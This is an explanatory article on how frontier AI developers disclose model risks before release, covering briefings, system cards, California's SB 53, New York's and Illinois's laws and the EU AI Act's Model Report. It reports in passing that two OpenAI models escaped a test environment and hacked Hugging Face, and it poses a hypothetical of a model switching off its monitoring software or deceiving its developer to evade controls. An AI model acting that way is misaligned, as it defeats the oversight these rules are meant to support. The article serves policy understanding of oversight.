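# Pre-release briefings and disclosure of material risks for frontier AI models

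## Who is told what before a frontier model is released

Pre-release disclosure is what an AI developer tells outsiders about a new model before the public can use it: what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what could go wrong and which safeguards are in place. Developers publish some of this information online and give some to regulators in confidence, to security agencies in meetings, or to a few companies that try the model early. Who is told what depends on the country, the developer's size and how dangerous the model seems. Most of the binding rules date from 2025 or later, and much of the practice still depends on promises and habit.

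### Frontier models, safety frameworks and system cards

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering questions about chemistry and planning a trip. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Which models meet that definition changes as the technology improves. This works for a company's promise but not for a statute, because a developer must be able to work out in advance whether a law applies to it. Legislators therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the Californian threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold of 10²⁵. Compute is only a rough measure of danger, but Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that a developer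 can report the expected figure before training starts, so a government knows early that a model is approaching a threshold.

Readers of a risk report need to distinguish the model from the product, or system, built around it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Many safeguards (measures that limit misuse or unwanted behaviour) are part of the system, so a tester who works with the model alone may find abilities that an ordinary customer would never reach.

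A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, and conditions under which the developer stops a deployment. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two levels. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for models at the High level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm, OpenAI halts further development until its safeguards and security meet a stricter standard.

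A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Developers write the framework before they know what the next model will be able to do, and they publish the card with the finished model. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the model meets the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities and listed the protections it had added. A reader with both documents can check whether the company did what it said it would at that level. California now requires a public report of this kind, called a transparency report, while signatories of the EU Code of Practice send the European regulator a fuller, non-public Model Report.

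### The stages of a release

Releasing a frontier model takes weeks or months, and the company uses the model internally well before the launch.

Belfield proposes that disclosure begin before training. Until recently, governments first heard of a powerful new model from the company's own blog post and could only react. Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a developer could share in advance, including the expected training dates, compute and capability level, and which outside bodies will test the model and for how many weeks. Governments could also check these items against one another. Compute, data and training time together roughly predict capability, so a government could question a company forecast that does not fit the other figures. One objection is that dates and compute could reveal costs and launch plans to competitors. Belfield accepts this for some items and proposes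 weighing each one separately, with sensitive details going only to trusted recipients such as the home government.

Next, the developer's own staff use the model, often to write code or do further AI research. Bengio and colleagues count this as deployment too, and note that outsiders know especially little about it. A disclosure duty that starts only at public launch misses this stage, when harm can already occur. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. The same article relays an Axios report that staff at both companies had warned of unreleased systems more powerful than anything on sale. Axios relied on more than two dozen sources, so readers cannot check the details, but an Anthropic spokesperson conceded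 on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, which it had to pass before internal use.

Government institutes and independent evaluators test the model, sometimes while the company's staff are already using it. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team which finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or access.

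Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model before general release, usually to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, announcing a limited preview in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and planning general availability "in the coming weeks". The first group had about 20 partners, all approved by the US government, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, AsiaOne reported in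 *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Users can get different capabilities when a model is launched publicly. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers" that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research, only to vetted customers. One model can therefore be at two stages of release at once, and a developer who writes only that a model "has been released" leaves out which version was released and who received it.

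### Notifying, briefing, giving access, publishing, consulting

"We told the government" can mean several quite different things. The recipient can do much more after some of them than after others.

To notify someone is to state that a model exists or is on its way. The recipient can prepare: a cyber agency can put staff on standby, and a testing institute can keep some weeks free. It cannot yet judge the risk. OpenAI gave notice of this sort on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then still unreleased. (That went a little beyond bare notice, since it named the risk.)

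In a briefing, the developer explains the risks to officials, who can ask questions and check whether the explanation is consistent, but they still have only the developer's account. Before the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government, according to a company post that Constellation Research quotes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*.

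Giving others access to a model lets them test it themselves instead of relying on the developer's account, and they may find a failure the developer missed. In November 2026, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with internal models and, depending on the evaluation, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

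The public version of a disclosure, such as the Astra system card, tends to contain the least technical detail because competitors and attackers can read it too. But publishing it also lets anyone compare it with the company's earlier statements and hold the company to it.

Consulting people means asking for their views while the decision can still change, and giving them enough information and time to answer. For example, a developer would be consulting a group of hospitals if, before fixing a launch date, it asked them which safeguards they would need, and then told them what it changed as a result. An email to the same hospitals a day before launch would be a notice, because they could prepare for the release but not influence it.

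A partner may have had access to a model for a month and still not know about a failure the developer saw in its own tests, because nobody briefed the partner. A briefing can also work like a consultation. After OpenAI's preview in June, the administration asked for a restricted start, and OpenAI agreed. But the US government can make requests that a company will find hard to refuse. Patients or small businesses given the same briefing would not have comparable influence, so their say depends largely on whether the developer asks for their views.

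### Four audiences and what each has to decide

Regulators and governments have to decide whether to leave the release alone, ask for a delay or a narrower launch, or open an inquiry. They also run services that a new model may affect. Belfield mentions cyber defence, policing, schools and retraining programmes as things a government could prepare with warning. A release date and a capability forecast may be enough for that preparation, but deciding whether to ask for a delay requires test results.

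Partners include early testers, customers who build products on the model, and organisations whose software or infrastructure it could help to attack. They decide whether to adopt the model, what to disconnect and what to repair first. When OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber, it passed 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of the affected software, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Independent verification of the model's results remains limited, according to the same article. Maintainers in that position need details of the flaw and the patch, and have little use for a general account of the model's risk level.

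Affected communities are people who bear a risk without a contract with the developer, such as patients of a hospital that an attacker could shut down, or workers whose employer adopts the model. They have to decide whether to accept the risk, object, or ask for protection, and if so, what kind. They need the information in plain language. They also need it earlier than anyone else outside the company, except perhaps the government, because they have no security team to act on it overnight.

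The public decides whether to use the model and for what. As voters and readers, people also judge whether the company kept its word and whether the rules are strict enough. Researchers and journalists do much of that checking for everyone else.

Outside evaluators are better understood as a channel to these audiences than as a fifth audience. Their findings help a regulator or a customer only if they reach people outside the developer. The arrangements of November 2026 vary in how widely findings are shared. ITPro describes OpenAI's own researchers as the "primary audience" of Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

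### From voluntary promises to binding rules

In July 2023 seven AI companies made the Biden administration a set of promises, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They committed to internal and external red-teaming, and to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. They also committed to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial tests. The promises applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight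 Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-deployment access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cites in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

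The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below those thresholds. Under the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies would be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and they would give more detailed information to trusted actors such as their home governments. Later rules kept this division in various forms.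 The commitments on consultation were much weaker. Signatories had only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders, including the public, take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

Binding rules arrived in 2025. That year the EU published its Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help them comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and on 29 September California's governor signed SB 53. Brookings observes that much of the Californian law requires large companies to do what they already claimed to be doing. That matters because a regulator can enforce a duty, and Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that companies had kept their earlier promises unevenly. Brookings leaves open whether the new reports will be informative or become boilerplate. US federal policy still relies on cooperation. Under Executive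 Order 14409, the government asks developers to submit certain models for its review but does not compel them.

In December 2026 the arrangements look roughly like this, leaving out thresholds and exceptions:

| Audience | Document or contact | Binding or voluntary | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Model Report (not public) | Binding duties under the AI Act; signing the Code is voluntary | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
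| Californian authorities | Summaries of risk assessments; incident reports | Binding | At set intervals; soon after an incident |
| US federal government | Briefing and early access | Voluntary | Before launch |
| Partners | Limited preview; warnings about flaws | Mostly voluntary or by contract | Usually before general release |
| Affected communities | No standard document | Voluntary as a rule | While plans can still change |
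| The public | Safety framework | Binding in California for large frontier developers; mostly voluntary elsewhere | In advance, with yearly review |
| The public | Transparency report or system card | Report binding in California; card largely custom | By the time of deployment |

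## What US state laws require a developer to publish

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although the heaviest duties in Illinois start a year later. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied long passages of SB 53, and much of what follows about California therefore applies in all three states.

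Summaries of these laws are not always reliable. For example, the explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says SB 53's fines can reach 10 million dollars for repeated violations. The statute, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), caps fines at one million dollars per violation, with no higher limit for repeat offenders. The explainer also says the public will see incident reports, but the statute exempts them from California's public records law.

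### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model, which is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The compute total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first version is released.

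Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory owned by a big corporation is a large developer. A start-up with plenty of investment but little revenue is not, even if its model is dangerous. The legislature noted in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

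### What triggers a report and what goes into it

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a developer can give a model to outside testers without publishing a report.

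A limited preview is harder to classify because SB 53 has no special rule for previews. If a developer gives a model to twenty partners to look for weaknesses in it, the main purpose is arguably evaluation. If the partners use the model to repair their own software, that is ordinary use, and the report is due before they begin. SB 53 also does not define "substantially modified". A large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, which in practice lets it set its own threshold.

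Every frontier developer's report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns risk, so a developer below the revenue line can comply without mentioning any dangerous capabilities.

Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for the model. SB 53 does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none may lawfully say so. A developer may put all of this in its system card rather than in a separate document.

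The summaries refer back to the framework, so a report can only be as thorough as the framework behind it. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address. These include the thresholds, safeguards and protection of weights usual in such policies, as well as the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must comply with them once it has published them. OpenAI allegedly breached this duty with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer may change its framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The text does not require it to wait for those 30 days before releasing a model under the new rules.

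### Which risks count as catastrophic

The four summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

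- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer can also ignore risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

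The definition therefore excludes many of the harms that worry the public, including discrimination, loss of privacy, job losses and harm to users' mental health. It also excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents, even if the total is far above a billion dollars.

More surprisingly, the second item in the list covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to write an exploit, checked each step and then shut down a chain of hospitals, more than 50 people could die. But because a human supervised the model throughout, on a plain reading the attack would fall outside the definition. Developers themselves take this risk seriously, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra discusses cyber capabilities at length. A company that wrote only what SB 53 requires could leave out much of that material.

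### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. The ban applies wherever the statement is made, including in a transparency report, a blog post, an interview or a remark to a legislator.

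The word "misleading" matters because a developer can mislead people without writing anything untrue. For example, a company might announce that outside experts found no way to make a model help with a biological weapon, but leave out that the experts had two days and no access to the version it is about to release. SB 53 does not spell out the tests for whether such an omission is material.

The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that ran sound tests and reported the results honestly has a defence if it later turns out to be wrong. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but never tested it would probably fail the reasonableness condition.

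Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They do not need approval in advance, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The redaction rule applies only when a developer removes something from a document. SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments, so a developer that leaves an unfavorable test result out of a summary has not redacted anything and does not have to explain the omission under that rule. The reader's main protection is then the ban on misleading statements.

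The state Attorney General is the only person who can sue for the penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and the one-million-dollar maximum equals 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer becomes large. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. (Other laws may still apply, since the duties in SB 53 come on top of existing ones.)

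### What goes to the state in confidence

SB 53 requires separate, non-public reporting on internal use, which begins before any transparency report is due. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

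All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
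- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model against its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under these definitions, a serious event can go unreported. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

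Suppose a company's engineers find that an unreleased model has been switching off the software that monitors it. The company may have to file an incident report, and its next quarterly summary should cover any risk assessment that follows. The public will see neither document. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly account of incidents, but in an anonymous and aggregated form that will not identify the company.

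### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, after pressure from the technology industry the final text reduced the duties that the legislature had passed that summer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment of 27 March 2026 brought the act even closer to California's SB 53. The two laws now define catastrophic risk and a large frontier developer in the same way, and require the same contents in the transparency report.

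The differences lie mostly in how the state supervises developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement is now in the state's General Business Law, in the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement is closer to a company registration than to a risk report, since it covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The office can also make rules and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements, so New York's list of required documents could grow without new legislation.

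Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the first of the three laws to require an independent audit. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

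The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe, so a developer with weak thresholds could meet them all and pass.

Law firms disagree about when Illinois starts requiring transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed, gives January 2028 as the start date for both transparency reporting and audits. Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit duties start in 2028 and everything else in 2027. The text fits the earlier date better, because the framework and audit provisions each have their own start date and the transparency report provision has none. But a large developer's report has to summarise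 assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. A company that already publishes a Californian report can avoid most of the problem by using it in Illinois from January 2027, provided it also puts the risk summaries in the machine-readable format that only Illinois requires.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
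| Trigger for the public report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Content | Seven basic items; large developers add four risk summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline | By the time of deployment | Same | Same |
| Recipient | The public, on the developer's website | Same | Same |
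| Internal-use summaries (large developers) | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to, to the state emergency management agency |
| Incident reports | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the new office | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
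| Disclosure statement (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the publication and reporting rules (large developers only) | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for the first violation, 3 million for each later one | 1 million dollars for the first violation, 3 million for each later one |

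For a company that operates in all three states, the strictest version of each duty is the practical standard. A developer that learns of an incident should plan to report it within 72 hours, because California's 15-day deadline applies only to the report filed there. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until its investigation is complete.

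### California's new rules for auditors

California does not require AI audits, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about AI auditors. Neither adds to what a developer must publish.

SB 813 creates a status for auditors called "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply for this status and what expertise and independence they need. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any company to hire such an organisation as a condition of releasing a model. (GovBuddy's summary, above the text, describes a state commission that is not in the enacted version.) The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary. An audit might still help a developer in court, because if someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an auditor worked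 to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 sets stricter rules, but for auditors rather than developers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct.

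Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, when California's designation scheme will still be new and its register will not yet be required. The first auditors of frontier developers will therefore have to show their competence in some other way.

### The compelled-speech challenge

The most serious legal threat to these laws comes from a lawsuit over a different law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also argued that consumers care much more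 about how well a product works than about the data behind it, as the National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) reports.

In March 2026 a federal district court in California refused to suspend AB 2013. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. He reasoned that the information helps people decide which model to use or rely on, according to passages quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He also found nothing in the statute to suggest that California was trying to influence what xAI's models say. The ruling was preliminary and found only that the law is likely constitutional.

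SpaceXAI took the case to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. California has asked that court to uphold the decision, arguing that public transparency is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three legal tests the judges could apply, and much depends on which they choose. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. The district court used an intermediate test. California could win under that test and still end up with weaker transparency laws, because companies would have better grounds to sue over other disclosure laws and delay them. The state and its supporters therefore want the most lenient test, rational basis.

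SB 53 is not at issue in that case, but a broad ruling could affect it, along with the New York and Illinois acts. SB 53 would be easier to defend in some respects, because its redaction clause protects trade secrets and large developers write their own frameworks, which makes it harder to claim that the state is imposing a viewpoint. It is more open to challenge in another respect, because a summary of catastrophic risk contains judgements that the company might prefer not to publish, whereas where a company got its data is a matter of fact. The argument about informing customers is also weaker, because most potential victims of a biological attack never bought anything from the developer, so California would probably have to rely on public safety as well.

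### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (pre-empts) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer that works for a federal agency should therefore check whether its contract restricts what it can publish.

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025 an executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and a National AI Legislative Framework followed in March 2026. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports. None of these steps cancels SB 53. An executive order can direct federal officials to sue a state, but only a valid federal law or regulation, or a court ruling, can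 displace the state's law.

The Colorado case is also a poor guide to what would happen to the frontier laws. The Justice Department's equal protection complaint claims that Colorado compels discrimination by race and sex, and a duty to summarise bioweapon tests raises no such question. One of xAI's own arguments applies more easily to the frontier laws. The company objects that Colorado, where it has no offices, is regulating work done entirely outside the state (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Developers could make the same complaint about Illinois or New York, although the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

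State frontier AI laws have so far been similar, despite opponents' worry that fifty states will make fifty sets of rules. California's governor presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states have followed it closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. That description fits the transparency report, but it fits incident deadlines and audits less well because the three states still differ on them.

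California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident reporting. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

### Paperwork without safety

Even if the laws survive in court, they may not make models safer. None of the three acts lets a state block a release. A developer could publish a report that describes a serious catastrophic risk, explain that its framework permits the release, and go ahead.

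Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who backs California in the AB 2013 case, told Transformer that "transparency is the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling." The California Legislature justified SB 53 on the narrower ground that the leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A law can fix those reporting gaps, and SB 53 also gives the Attorney General grounds to sue a large developer that does not follow its own framework.

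The objection is strongest for developers below the revenue threshold, whose required reports contain nothing about risk. For large developers, its strength depends largely on whether outsiders can compare the published summary with the underlying tests. Outsiders usually cannot do this in California. Auditors in Illinois will be able to from 2028, but their job is to check the company's compliance, and they have no power to delay a launch.

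## What the European regulator must receive

The most detailed disclosure document in the European Union is confidential. Under the AI Act, developers send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the public sees at most a summary. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Older models have until August 2027 to comply. Two models from the same company may therefore be at different stages, so the company's name alone is not enough to tell which duties apply, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

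### Which models pose systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale.

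Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities in this definition if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, engineers estimate this total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

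The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. Designation will matter more if developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will. The two weeks usually start when the developer learns this, because companies plan the compute for a large training run before they begin it. The notice can be due months before launch, when the developer has no test results to report. This gives the Commission some of the early warning that Belfield wants, though with much less detail.

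In its notice, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply. Failing to notify is a poor strategy, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it discovers the model by other means.

### From four duties to ten commitments

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence. The Code of Practice, rather than Article 55, calls for a report at launch. Its Safety and Security chapter spells out the four duties in ten commitments.

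*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company can carry out every measure and still have to answer the AI Office's questions.

The first commitment is to write a safety framework. It must set measurable risk tiers, with safeguards for each, and identify who in the company is responsible. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions. The developer must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if an incident or a change in the models casts doubt on it, and log what it changed and why.

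Commitments 2 to 6 cover the work that the framework describes. Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy, public mental health or democratic processes. This range of risks is much broader than the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The cyber item also covers a criminal who supervises the model at every step, a case that SB 53 appears to leave out.

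For each risk, the developer works out scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, by a standard that it sets itself but has to justify to the regulator.

The chapter leaves consultation mostly to the developer. It lists interviews with lay people and community consultations as possible research methods, along with web searches and literature reviews. Data protection law has separate consultation rules.

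### Inside the Model Report

Commitment 7 is the Model Report, which applies the framework to one model. (Commitment 8 deals with responsibilities inside the company.)

| Part of the Model Report | Required content |
|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, training method and data; capabilities and tendencies; past and expected uses; the versions on offer and how their risks and safeguards differ; intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message) |
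| Reasons the risk is acceptable | A detailed justification with safety margins; conditions under which it would no longer hold; how the company made the decision |
| Evaluation evidence | All results relevant to systemic risk; how the tests worked and how the company scored them; sample inputs and outputs; the risk with and without safeguards |
| Outside assessment | Available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers; why the company chose these evaluators, or why it used none |
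| Safeguards | All safety and security measures; the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outlook | Development plans for the next six months; discoveries that change the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training method |

The conditions under which the justification would fail are especially useful to a regulator, because the AI Office can hold a company to them. If the company writes that its cyber risk is acceptable as long as only vetted customers can use the model, and then opens access to everyone, it has to update the report.

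The evidence requirement closes the gap that SB 53 leaves when a summary omits an unfavorable result. Signatories of the Code must send the AI Office all relevant results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read what the model did. Five samples will rarely reveal an uncommon failure. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, five random runs have about a 5 percent chance of including an example. But the AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and the developer must disclose, without being asked, any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

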